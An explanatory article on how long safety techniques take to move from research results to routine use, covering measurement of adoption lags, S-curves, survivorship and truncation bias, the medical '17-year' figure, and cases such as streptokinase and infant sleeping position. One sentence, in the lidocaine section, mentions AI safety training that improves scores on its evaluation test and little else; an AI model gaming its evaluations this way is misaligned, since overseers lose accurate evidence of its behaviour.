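# How long safety techniques take to go from research result to routine use

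## What an adoption lag is and how it is measured

Safety techniques in medicine, engineering and software can take from a few years to several decades to enter ordinary practice after researchers first show that they work. An adoption lag is the time between a stated start event, such as the publication of a result, and a stated end event, such as use in half of the cases where the technique applies. Routine use means use by default in ordinary practice, in a stated share of those cases.

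The delay also matters to people who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI). Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Its results protect nobody until frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), build them into the systems they train and run. If dangerous systems are ten years away and the lag is eight years, research finished after the second year will arrive too late.

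### One history, several lags

Take an invented device, a sensor that shuts off a gas boiler when carbon monoxide builds up, and suppose that its history ran like this:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Engineers publish a test in which the sensor works |
| 1983 | One manufacturer offers it as an extra on its most expensive boiler |
| 1986 | A field trial in several thousand homes convinces the national safety committee |
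| 1988 | A redesigned sensor costs little and lasts as long as the boiler |
| 1989 | The building code recommends the sensor |
| 1993 | Half of the boilers sold that year have one |
| 2005 | Half of the boilers in people's homes have one |

The length of the sensor's adoption lag depends on the start and end events chosen. Measured from publication, the lag was 3 years to first sale, 9 years to inclusion in the building code, and 25 years to use in half of all homes. Changing the start event matters just as much. The sensor reached half of all homes 16 years after it entered the building code, and 40 years after a 1965 patent on the sensing material. All these figures are correct, so a lag is of little use unless both events are stated.

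In real cases, too, the measured lag depends on the chosen start and end points. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) traced seven health interventions from "discovery", which they defined as the point when researchers define a clear intervention and select it for testing, to the start of a national roll-out in the United Kingdom. For smoking, they counted 26 years from the first evidence of harm to health to a ban on television advertising, and 54 years to a widespread advertising ban. Starting instead from the first evidence on passive smoking, they counted 39 years to widespread bans. They concede that the choice of start point is somewhat arbitrary.

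Economists who study how technology spreads between countries use "adoption lag" in a narrower sense. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measure it from a technology's invention to its arrival in a given country, and find an average of 42 years across 25 technologies and 139 countries. They measure how heavily a country then uses the technology separately, as intensity of use, so the 42-year average understates the time to routine use, perhaps by decades. Over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap in arrival dates but fell further behind in intensity.

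### The four parts of a lag

A total says little about what held a technique up. For that it helps to split the delay into four parts:

- The evidence lag runs from a first positive result until those who decide treat it as established. For the boiler sensor it lasted 6 years, from the published test to the end of the field trial.
- The maturation lag is the time needed to turn a demonstrated idea into something ordinary practitioners can use at acceptable cost. The sensor took 8 years, up to the redesign of 1988.
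- The uptake lag runs from a usable, accepted technique until organisations choose to use it. Counting to half of new sales, that took 5 years.
- The turnover lag is the time until owners have replaced or refitted the old equipment that lacks the technique. Householders keep a working boiler, as drivers keep a working car, and this part took another 12 years.

These add up to 31 years, although the whole history took 25, because the field trial and the redesign overlapped for six years and a simple sum counts those years twice. When stages overlap, speeding up the one that is easiest to hurry may not shorten the whole lag. If the trial had ended in 1984, households would not have got sensors any sooner, because the cheap version did not exist until 1988. Finishing the redesign two years earlier, however, would have brought every later date forward by two years.

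The parts can also happen out of order. The manufacturer in the example sold sensors three years before the committee accepted the evidence, and there are real cases in medicine. According to Hanney and colleagues, a British policy statement covered services that treat schizophrenia early before anyone had published a review of the research. To handle such cases, they drew research and implementation as overlapping tracks and counted the time on each track only until work on the next began. For example, a community study of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm (a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery) ran from 1984 until it reported in 1991, but the first large randomised trial started in 1989, so they counted five years for that stage instead of seven.

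*Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes* describes a finer division, a framework by Proctor and colleagues that separates the time from a technique's availability to its adoption, the time needed to train staff to deliver it faithfully, and the time to spread it through an organisation. These periods would fall mostly within the uptake lag as defined here. Separating them is useful because a hospital can decide to use a technique long before its staff are able to use it.

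### The adoption curve

Once a technique has its first users, the share of possible users who have adopted it usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn across American states in 1957. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, sorts later explanations into two groups. In one, adopters learn from each other, so use spreads much like an infection. In the other, organisations adopt at different times because they differ in size, skills and other characteristics.

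The usual formula for the S is the logistic function:

p(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here p(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, K is the ceiling that the share approaches, and r sets the speed. The midpoint, t₀, is when adoption reaches half its ceiling and grows fastest. If everyone eventually adopts, K equals 1, and the odds of adoption, p/(1 − p), equal e^(r(t − t₀)), so they multiply by the same factor every year. Going from 10% to 90% adoption raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase that takes ln(81)/r years, or about 4.4/r.

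Suppose r is 0.3 per year, so that the odds grow by about 35% annually. Adoption then takes 8 years to rise from 1% to 10%, and another 14.6 years to reach 90%. An impatient observer could easily dismiss the technique during those first 8 years.

Published durations often use other windows. *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) puts the internet's average spread within a country at 16.1 years, measured from 1% to 99% of the ceiling. Over that window the odds grow 9,801-fold, so r is about 0.57, and the same curve takes 7.7 years to go from 10% to 90%. *The 'b's' Knees* (Levinson, 2026) shows that several rules for dating the "rapid growth" phase of a logistic curve amount to different choices of window. One rule uses the points where the curve's third derivative is zero, which implies a window from about 21% to 79%. For the internet this would give 4.6 years, so two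 technologies with reported durations of 16.1 and 4.6 years could have identical curves.

The logistic curve is convenient, but real adoption departs from it in ways that matter for forecasts. The logistic is symmetric about its midpoint, while the Gompertz curve, another common choice according to *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017), reaches its fastest growth earlier and takes longer to level off. A constant r is also doubtful. In *Investigating international new product diffusion speed*, Hartman, Mallick and Talukdar (2012) let the speed vary over time for mobile phones, home computers, camcorders and CD players, and found that it started high, dropped, and then rose again. They suggest that enthusiasts buy early, and that falling prices and better products later persuade more cautious buyers.

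The formula is better at describing past adoption than at predicting it. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) points out that an analyst needs data from beyond the midpoint to determine the timescale. Before then, many combinations of speed and ceiling fit the observations about equally well, so a technique at 5% use may level off at 8% or at 90%.

The curve also depends on what one counts. A count of hospitals that have adopted a checklist includes both those that use it in every operation and those that use it in one out of ten. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies no longer follows a logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively adopters use them. For equipment, the share of new sales and the share of everything in use also follow separate curves, which reached the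 halfway mark twelve years apart in the boiler example.

### Techniques that never arrive, and techniques still on their way

Survivorship bias lowers the average lag, even when everyone agrees on the start and end events. A technique that nobody adopts has no end event, so it has no lag and is left out of the average.

The size of the problem depends on how many techniques fail, and in at least one sample nearly all of them did. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 articles, published in major basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a new treatment or preventive measure. About two decades later, 27 of the promised technologies had reached a published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one favourable trial. Five were licensed for clinical use, and one was in wide use. An average lag computed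 from those five would describe only 5% of the sample and would be a poor guide to a new result's prospects. For all 101, the median time to licensed use was longer than the follow-up period, regardless of how quickly the five were licensed. Some of the other 96 presumably deserved to fail, since promising laboratory findings are often wrong, so they shouldn't all be counted as good techniques that doctors neglected.

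Studies that start with techniques already in use and work backwards have this selection built in. *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?* (Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a study prompted by medicine's much-quoted seventeen-year figure. The study will time 159 articles on anaemia drugs for kidney patients, all drawn from the evidence behind an existing guideline. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that this is not typical, since a result may not have entered a guideline by the time someone looks. The study can show how long successful results took to be adopted, but not how long a new result will take if it is adopted at all, which is what a forecaster usually has to estimate.

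The other error concerns recent techniques, which have not had time to show a long lag. Epidemiologists know this error well. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* describes a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in the sample who fell ill on 20 March must have died within 16 days, and anyone who fell ill on 31 March must have died within 5, because people who lived longer could not yet be included. People who fell ill later therefore seem to have died faster, even if the disease had not changed. In the same way, a technique published in 2020 and in routine use by 2026 has a lag of six years at most.

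A small calculation shows roughly how large the effect is. If a field publishes three techniques every year, which take 5, 15 and 25 years to be adopted, the true average lag is 15 years. After thirty years, an analyst who averages the lags of all the techniques adopted so far gets about 11 years. An analyst who includes only techniques published in the past ten years gets 5. The underestimate is larger in a field whose output is growing quickly, because more of its techniques are recent.

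*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* treats truncation and censoring as separate biases, and the same distinction applies to the adoption of safety techniques. With truncation, techniques still awaiting adoption are missing from the data. With right censoring, which is much easier to correct for, they are included, but the analyst knows only a minimum lag, such as "at least six years so far".

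It is hard to say how far truncation distorts the apparent speed-up in the spread of technology. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag between countries of 117 years for mechanical spindles, invented in 1779, and 2 years for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. But 4G entered commercial use in 2009 and their data end in 2023, so the average cannot include any country that takes twenty years to adopt it. They also use different starting events, dating 4G from its commercial launch but electric cars, which have a lag of 37 years, from a 1973 prototype. Still, the acceleration is probably partly real. Kidney transplants and personal computers each have an average lag of 14 years, compared with 66 for a steelmaking process from 1855, and both have existed long enough for much longer lags to appear in the data.

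The standard correction is the Kaplan–Meier method, borrowed from studies of patient survival, which counts each unadopted technique for as long as it has been observed. Suppose an analyst has 20 techniques, and 4 reach routine use within five years, leaving 80% unadopted. Six of the remaining 16 are only five years old, so they count for the first five years and then drop out of the calculation. Of the 10 older ones, 5 reach routine use by year ten, which halves the unadopted share to 40%. The method therefore estimates that 60% of techniques reach routine use within ten years, whereas a plain count of 9 out of 20 would give 45%. This assumes that the younger techniques will be adopted at the same rate as the older ones. It also requires a list compiled without regard to which techniques succeeded, and such lists are rare outside medicine.

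## The seventeen-year figure in medicine

Medical researchers often write that it takes 17 years for research to reach practice. The usual source is *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000), a six-page review article. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) found that 2,237 papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, had cited the review by April 2025. Of the 135 most recent in English, 77 cited it for the 17-year gap and another 28 for the general point that implementation takes too long.

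An early and influential restatement came in *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an Institute of Medicine report on American health care. It cited Balas and Boren for a lag of about 15 to 20 years between the discovery of better treatments and their routine use, but Balas and Boren's calculation does not start at discovery.

### Where the 17 years come from

Balas and Boren took nine procedures, most of them vaccinations, screening tests or routine checks. For each they found the year of a landmark trial and a recent American estimate of the share of eligible patients who received the procedure. Dividing the share by the number of years in between gave an annual increase. The calculation can be repeated by dating each estimate of use from the source they cite:

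| Procedure | Landmark trial | Later use | Increase per year (points) | Years to 50% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26.4 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45.0 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28.1 |
| Eye examination for diabetic patients | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 20.8 |
| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12.1 |
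| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Test for hidden blood in stool | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 17.6 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 12.5 |

The nine rates average 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, a procedure that nobody used when its trial appeared would reach 50% use after 15.6 years.

They then split the 15.6 years in two. Earlier studies suggested that databases take about 0.3 years to index a paper, and that its findings take at least 6 more to reach reviews and textbooks. Subtracting those 6.3 years leaves 9.3 for the step from textbooks to practice. Neta (2021), in *Advancing Cancer Control and Equity through Implementation Science*, reproduces their diagram, which has two further stages of 0.5 and 0.6 years between a paper's submission and its publication, bringing the total to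 16.7 years.

The 17 years run from the submission of a paper to use in half of eligible patients. The figure is a sum of stages that different researchers measured on different samples, though Balas and Boren call it an average.

Reviewers of the literature on research lags objected in 2011 that the source for the 6 years gives a range of 6 to 13, which would make the total 17 to 23 years. This correction seems to be a mistake, because the 17-year figure depends almost entirely on the 15.6 years. The 9.3 years for the last stage were calculated by subtracting the time to reach textbooks from the 15.6, so a slower route into textbooks would shorten the last stage (to 2.3 years, if reaching textbooks took 13.3) and leave the total unchanged.

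The 15.6-year figure, however, rests on weak assumptions. Only four of the nine procedures had passed 50% use, so the dates for the other five were projected along a straight line, whereas adoption usually follows an S-curve. If 1% of patients were already receiving diabetic foot care in 1993, a logistic curve through the 1998 level of 20% would reach 50% after about 7 years, compared with 12.5 on the straight line. For procedures already past 50%, the straight line gives too short a time, though the error is smaller. Mammography would take 12.6 years on a logistic curve, compared with 10.7 on the line. The assumption of zero use at the start is also doubtful. The landmark flu trial compared live vaccines with killed ones, so flu vaccines existed before it.

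Averaging the rates also gives slow procedures too little weight. Suppose one procedure gains 1 point a year and another gains 5. They reach 50% after 50 and 10 years, an average of 30 years, but their average rate of 3 points a year implies only 16.7. The nine projected times in the last column range from 8.5 to 45 years, with a mean of 20.2 and a median of 17.6. The same data and straight-line projections can therefore yield 16, 18 or 20 years, depending on the averaging method.

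### The claim that 14% of research reaches practice

People often quote the seventeen-year figure alongside the claim that only 14% of original research ever benefits patients. *Overcoming challenges to dissemination and implementation of research findings in under-resourced countries* (2018) attributes this claim to Balas and Boren. The text of their article does not contain the 14% figure, but it follows from their diagram, which shows losses of 18%, 46%, 35% and 50% on the way from original research to reviews and textbooks. Multiplying the shares that remain after each loss gives 0.82 × 0.54 × 0.65 × 0.50, or about 14%.

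The four losses come from negative results that never reached print, papers without usable numbers, and databases that indexed trials inconsistently. None of them measures whether doctors used a result. The percentages also come from unrelated samples. One study concerned research on the reproductive hazards of cocaine, and another tested how well a database search could find trials on liver disease. Multiplying the percentages assumes that each applies to medical research in general. Much of the lost research had found no effect, so it would have given doctors no new treatment to adopt, though people writing reviews needed to know about it.

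Later writers have used the same 14% figure for much more alarming claims. *Evidence-based intervention sustainability strategies* (2019) gives it as the share of "evidence-based research outcomes" that are implemented. Chu's *Implementation science* (2024) gives it as the share of successful behavioural health interventions that enter practice. A reader would conclude that 86% of treatments known to work go unused, but nothing in the diagram supports that.

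Direct counts give smaller shares still. According to *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* (2022), of the 17.1 million medical papers published between 1990 and early 2019 that other researchers had cited, only 16,752, or 0.1%, appeared in a guideline or policy document. For phase III trials, the large late-stage trials that test whether a treatment works, eLife's *Less than one in ten Phase III clinical trials are ever cited* (2023) reports that fewer than 10% are cited at the point of care. The shares differ mostly because the first covers medical papers of every kind, and most medical papers are not meant to change what doctors do.

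### The same number for different intervals

A 2011 review found 23 papers that quantified delays in health research, but few were comparable. Some researchers measured the time from ethics approval to publication, others measured from a drug's first synthesis to its approval, and one pair traced the electrocardiogram back 306 years. Only Balas and Boren measured the time until findings were used in practice.

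Yet three of the estimates, including Balas and Boren's, came to 17 years. Grant, Green and Mason (2003) traced citations back four generations from papers on the care of newborn babies, and got 17 years for three advances, 13 for another and 21 for a fifth. Wratschko (2009) gave 17 years as the upper limit for the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. The reviewers thought the agreement might reflect a limit on the delays anyone can measure, because citation indexes and people's memories don't go back indefinitely. The three figures do not corroborate each other, because the delay between discovery and sale is not evidence of the delay between publication and use.

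The number matters because economists use it when they estimate what research is worth. In a 2008 calculation for British cardiovascular research, the health gains alone gave a return of 9% a year if the lag was 17 years. With a lag of 10 years the return rose to 13%, and with 25 it fell to 6%.

British economists later used the same method for other diseases. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* (2014) puts the time from spending to health gain at 15 years, and *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* (2018) puts it at 16. The economists measured the average age of the papers that clinical guidelines cite, which was 8 years for cancer and 9 for musculoskeletal disease, and added an estimated 7 years: 3 between funding and publication and 4 between recommendation and health gain. The average age is an imperfect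 measure of the delay because guidelines keep citing important papers long after first acting on them, including one cancer paper that was 88 years old.

### Newer measurements

Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021), in *Revisiting time to translation*, kept the 50% threshold but replaced the straight line with American survey data, looking for the year in which use of each of five cancer-control practices rose above half. Two of the practices were vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer, and "co-testing", which adds an HPV test to the usual smear test.

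| Practice | Landmark study | First guideline | Use above 50% | Years from study to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 1971 | 1980 | 1992 | 21 |
| Doctors' advice to quit smoking | 1979 | 1996 | 1992 | 13 |
| Colorectal cancer screening | 1993 | 1996 | 2008 | 15 |
| HPV co-testing | 1999 | 2004 | 2013 | 14 |
| HPV vaccination | 2002 | 2006 | 2016 | 14 |

Khan and colleagues report an average of about 15 years, which they describe as a marginal improvement on 17. But they count from publication, so the comparable earlier figure is 15.6 years, which leaves almost no improvement.

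Both studies cover mammography. Use passes 50% late in 1992 on Balas and Boren's straight line, and the survey data give the same year. Khan and colleagues nevertheless report a lag of about 21 years, because they start from the first report of a New York trial in 1971, while Balas and Boren report about 11 years because they start from a 1982 follow-up by largely the same researchers. The choice of starting point accounts for about half of the longer lag.

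Some of the other dates are less certain than they look. There were no national data on doctors' advice to quit smoking until 1992, when 51.2% of smokers who had seen a doctor reported receiving it, so use may have passed 50% years earlier. The co-testing date is based on two regional studies, in Minnesota and Maryland. In a 2015 national survey, only about a third of women who reported a recent smear test also reported a co-test. For colorectal screening, the landmark trial tested one method, but the usage figure covers three.

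The choice of practices also favours ones that succeeded. Khan and colleagues needed a guideline and usable data for each practice. They left out lung cancer screening, which was new and had reached less than 5% of those eligible. They also had to leave out cancer treatments, because the recommended treatment kept changing before anyone could track its use. A national average hides large differences between groups. Colorectal screening rates passed 50% among non-Hispanic white Americans in 2005, Black Americans in 2008 and Hispanic Americans in 2018, giving lags of 12, 15 and 25 years.

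Guidelines do not always come before majority use. Doctors were advising most smokers to quit four years before the first guideline recommended doing so. On average across all five practices, the guideline came about 8 years after the study, and majority use came about 8 years after the guideline.

For new cancer treatments, the first of those steps now seems to be much faster, at least in Germany. In *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues (2025) used language-processing software to link trial registries and published trials to the national oncology guidelines. They identified 22 interventions that guideline updates recommended for the first time between 2022 and 2024, and checked each by hand. The recommendations came an average of 9 years after the first trial in humans began. The average time from a trial's publication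 to the recommendation was 1.7 years when a phase III trial supported it and 3 years when it relied on smaller, earlier-phase trials, presumably because a large trial is itself a reason to update a guideline.

One recommendation came almost 12 years after the trial was published, and a few came before the results were out. These numbers stop at the guideline, so they exclude the uptake lag, and they cover only treatments that were recommended. Most of the 9 years went into testing, so the figure mainly measures the evidence lag.

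In *Surgical implementation gap*, Schmidtke, Evison and colleagues (2022) asked instead whether practice in England followed the evidence at all. They screened 655 publicly funded studies published between 2006 and 2015 and found six trials of planned surgery that had findings surgeons could act on and that their earlier work had not covered. They then tracked the relevant operations in national hospital records from 2001 to 2020, tested for breaks in the trend, and interviewed 25 people, including surgeons and some of the trials' authors.

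Practice moved in line with three of the trials. After a trial favoured feeding stroke patients through a tube in the nose rather than one in the abdominal wall, practice took a decade to change. Surgeons had started resurfacing more kneecaps during knee replacements before the results of the supporting trial came out. Repair of abdominal aneurysms from inside the blood vessel rose and fell with the accumulating evidence. Practice did not follow the other three trials, but there were plausible reasons. A later trial superseded two trials on varicose veins, and surgery for acid reflux declined as more patients took medicines instead.

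Schmidtke and colleagues conclude that systematic failure to respond to evidence is no longer apparent in English planned surgery. Six trials are too few to strongly support that conclusion, and a trend in hospital records cannot show that a trial caused it. Still, the cases reveal an assumption behind every average lag, that practice should change after a given trial. Surgeons who wait for a second trial add to the measured delay, even though the second trial sometimes shows that they were right to wait.

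### Objections to the figure, and a better design

Thomson and colleagues raise four objections to quoting the 17-year figure. The first is that Balas and Boren's article does not support such a blanket statement, since the time varies with the specialty and with what counts as practice. The arithmetic supports this objection. If anything, their objection is too mild, because they still describe 17 years as an average across several studies.

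They also object that the evidence is 25 years old and predates both social media and most of the organised effort to speed up implementation. That is a good reason to measure again, but it doesn't show that adoption has become faster. Among practices followed until a majority used them, the best evidence of faster adoption is that the two HPV practices took 14 years each, and that evidence is weak given the doubts about co-testing.

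The most practically important objection is that nobody has established how long the lag should be. Some delay allows time for testing, adaptation and building trust, and a shorter lag is an improvement only for techniques that work. Thomson and colleagues point out that the rush to use new findings during the COVID-19 pandemic extended to unproven cures such as ivermectin. Much earlier, doctors gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients for 25 years without evidence that it helped. The last objection is that implementation researchers now have a more interesting story to tell about complex health systems. This concerns how they should justify their field and has no bearing on how long adoption takes.

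The protocol by Alper and colleagues would fix several of these faults. For each of its articles on anaemia drugs, it measures the lag from the date the results first became public, in a journal, a preprint or a trial registry, to the earliest guideline recommendation that used them. To find that recommendation, the investigators will check every paper that cites the article, oldest first. If a systematic review used the trial without making a recommendation, they will also search the papers citing the review. Using the earliest recommendation avoids the problem in the British studies, where a famous trial counted as "old" each time a guideline cited it again. The investigators will also merge multiple reports of the same trial and publish the whole distribution of lags instead of a single mean.

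The end event is again a guideline, which Alper and colleagues accept is only a proxy for what doctors do. They plan to compare articles from before 2000, 2000–2011, 2012–2019 and after 2019 to see whether transfer has become faster. The sample includes only articles that have already reached a guideline, so it leaves out recent ones that will take longer. This truncation will make transfer look faster for recent articles even if nothing has changed.

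### What range the estimates support

| Source | Start event | End event | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balas and Boren | Submission of a paper | Use in 50% of eligible patients | About 17 |
| Balas and Boren | Publication of a landmark trial | Use in 50% of eligible patients | 15.6 (8.5 to 45 for single procedures) |
| Khan and colleagues | Publication of a landmark study | Use in 50% of eligible patients | 15 (13 to 21) |
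| *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* | Spending on research | Health gain | 15, about 7 of them assumed |
| *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* | Spending on research | Health gain | 16, about 7 of them assumed |
| Borchert and colleagues | Start of the first human trial | Guideline recommendation | 9 (up to 21) |
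| Borchert and colleagues | Publication of a phase III trial | Guideline recommendation | 1.7 |
| Schmidtke and colleagues | Publication of a surgical trial | Change in national practice | From below zero to about 10; no such change for three of six |

A reasonable estimate of the time from a convincing published trial to use in half of eligible patients is 10 to 20 years, though some practices take much less time and others much more. The evidence for this range is mostly American and mostly about vaccination and screening, and the range applies only to practices that eventually become widely used. The time from publication to a guideline varies more, from under 2 years for recent cancer treatments supported by a large trial to 17 years for advice on smoking.

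The best of the newer figures cover different kinds of care, so adding them together would not give a sound total. The 9 years from first human trial to guideline are for German cancer treatments, and the 8 or so years from guideline to majority use are for American screening tests. Their sum is also 17, but it would have much the same flaw as the original figure, which combined indexing delays with flu vaccinations.

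## How much proof is enough

People deciding whether to use a new technique can adopt one that doesn't work or wait too long to adopt one that does. Demanding more proof makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common, so an evidence lag of zero would be a bad target. Doctors treating heart attacks in the 1970s and 1980s made both mistakes.

### Clot-dissolving drugs

A heart attack usually begins when a clot blocks an artery supplying the heart muscle. Between 1959 and 1988, researchers ran 33 trials of intravenous streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots. Most of the early trials were too small to show on their own whether the drug saved lives.

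Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992), in *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials and recommendations*, asked when randomised trials of treatments meant to prevent deaths from heart attack had, taken together, become convincing, and when experts began to act on them. They compared the dates of the trials with those of review articles and textbook chapters advising doctors on how to treat heart attacks.

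To date the proof, they used cumulative meta-analysis. A meta-analysis combines several trials into one estimate. Each trial yields an odds ratio (OR), the odds of death with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. In the simplest version, the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the logarithms:

ln OR = Σ wᵢ ln ORᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is 1 divided by the variance of trial i's estimate, which gives large trials more influence. The standard error of the combined estimate is 1/√(Σ wᵢ), so it shrinks with every added trial. In a cumulative meta-analysis, the analyst repeats the calculation each time a new trial appears and notes when the 95% confidence interval first excludes 1.

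The evidence that streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, helps treat heart attacks became statistically significant in 1973. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) reports an odds ratio of 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.92, after the first eight trials and 2,432 patients. The next 25 trials barely changed the estimate. Yet according to *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, the James Lind Library's history of the method, it took 13 years after the proof was available for more than half of experts to recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for specific groups of patients.

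Most experts took 10 years to accept antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, which make clots less likely to form. The first meta-analysis of these drugs came out after 4 years, and most experts waited another 6. An earlier meta-analysis would therefore have removed only part of the delay.

### Whether the proof was really there in 1973

The 13-year figure depends on accepting the 1973 result as proof. Boesen and Gluud (2024) reanalysed the trials in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* and disagreed.

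One of their objections concerns repeated testing. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level will wrongly show benefit or harm 5% of the time. With ten evenly spaced tests on accumulating data, this will happen at least once about 19% of the time. Statisticians correct for this by requiring a more extreme result while the data are few. Boesen and Gluud estimated that a conclusive answer needed 8,597 patients, and the 1973 analysis had 28% of that number. Its result was about 2.7 standard errors from no effect, but one common correction, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, would have required about 3.7 at that stage. Boesen and Gluud calculated that the evidence became conclusive only in 1985, with a trial called ISAM.

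By the time the ISAM results came out, researchers had already launched two far larger trials, GISSI, with almost 12,000 patients, and ISIS-II, with more than 17,000. Critics later called both wasteful because the answer had supposedly been available for over a decade. But if the proof dates from 1985, most experts accepted it within about a year.

Boesen and Gluud also doubt that anyone should have pooled the early trials. Some compared streptokinase with another drug, heparin, and others with glucose, a placebo or nothing, and they counted deaths over periods from three weeks to six months. When only trials with a placebo or no treatment were included, the benefit was still borderline at the end of GISSI. Boesen and Gluud work at the unit that developed their statistical method, and they did not register their analysis in advance. Their point about repeated testing is still sound, and a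 reasonable person could date the proof anywhere from 1973 to 1986.

### Adopting too early

Magnesium shows the risk of trusting a pooled result too soon. *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) compared it with streptokinase. Pooled trials of streptokinase reached a strict level of significance (P < 0.001) by 1977, after 15 trials. Magnesium reached the same level by 1990, after seven small trials, and in 1993 its supporters urged doctors to start using it without delay. ISIS-4, a very large trial, then found that magnesium had no benefit. Adopting every treatment that passed this level would have brought streptokinase into use about ten years sooner, but it would have brought in magnesium too.

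Doctors adopted lidocaine with even less proof. Heart attacks can cause fatal rhythm disturbances, and lidocaine suppresses some of them, so doctors widely gave it as a precaution for about 25 years. A meta-analysis published in 1989 found evidence against the practice, and Antman and colleagues found that type 1 antiarrhythmics, the class that includes lidocaine, significantly increased deaths. That result covers several drugs, so it doesn't show how many deaths lidocaine itself caused.

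Lidocaine's supporters treated a steadier heartbeat as proof that the drug prolonged life. Safety training for AI models can fail in a similar way, by improving scores on the test used to evaluate it and little else.

The profession was slow to accept streptokinase but quick to accept lidocaine, so an overly high standard of proof cannot explain the delay. A stricter standard would have kept lidocaine out, but it would have delayed streptokinase even longer. Promptly and carefully pooling trials that counted deaths would have helped with both.

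### Infant sleeping position

Sleeping on the front greatly increases a baby's risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), a sudden, unexplained death. For much of the twentieth century, experts advised parents to put babies to sleep that way. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reports a cumulative meta-analysis of 40 studies and compares it with the advice in 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain between 1940 and 2002.

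An early warning came in 1944, when a New York pathologist, Abramson, noted that two-thirds of babies thought to have suffocated had been lying face down. Health officials briefly campaigned against the position. The next year a paediatrician, Woolley, covered babies' faces with layers of blankets or a rubber sheet and reported that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under the rubber sheet. Woolley also objected that the suffocation theory made parents feel guilty. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in its 1955 edition and on their fronts in 1956. Spock later argued that babies on their backs might choke on vomit or develop a flattened head. Many other authors repeated these untested arguments.

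By 1970, two studies had compared the sleeping positions of babies who died with those of living babies. Their combined odds ratio for sleeping on the front compared with the back was 2.93 (confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Nobody published another such study until 1986, although several groups were collecting data. That year, the result for front sleeping compared with all other positions also became significant, with an odds ratio of 3.00 from five studies. Another meta-analysis, which the Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping position* (2026) dates to 1991, again found more than double the risk for babies sleeping on the front. The British "Back to Sleep" campaign began in November 1991, 21 years after the first significant result. SIDS then fell by 50–70% in many countries.

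Gilbert and colleagues estimate that harmful advice caused 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. For England and Wales, they counted deaths above 0.6 per 1,000 births, the rate in the year after the campaign. Attributing all 11,000 deaths to delay assumes that a campaign would have worked equally well by 1974. If the evidence was sufficient only in 1986, delay caused roughly 3,000 of them, at the average yearly rate.

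Two studies are limited evidence, and the confidence interval almost reached 1. But turning a baby over takes no extra effort, and no comparative study supported the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues add that even if the 1970 result was too weak to change practice, it should have prompted researchers to publish more studies sooner.

Waiting for clearer evidence had a further drawback, because harmful advice can partly hide the evidence against it when many people follow it. Families who follow health advice tend to have a lower risk of SIDS anyway, so while experts recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, front sleeping looked safer than it was. The pooled odds ratio for SIDS with front sleeping was 2.95 in studies done before the advice changed and 6.91 in those done afterwards.

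### What a delay has to buy

In *FAST*, a framework for assessing how quickly health innovations reach practice, Proctor, Ramsey and colleagues (2022) argue that moving quickly helps in crises and reduces inequities in care, while moving slowly allows time to gather adequate evidence that a technique is safe and will work in practice. The framework doesn't settle how much evidence is adequate. According to the definition quoted in *Enhancing Impact*, it measures speed starting from "synthesized recommendations based on actionable evidence", and most of the evidence lag is over by then.

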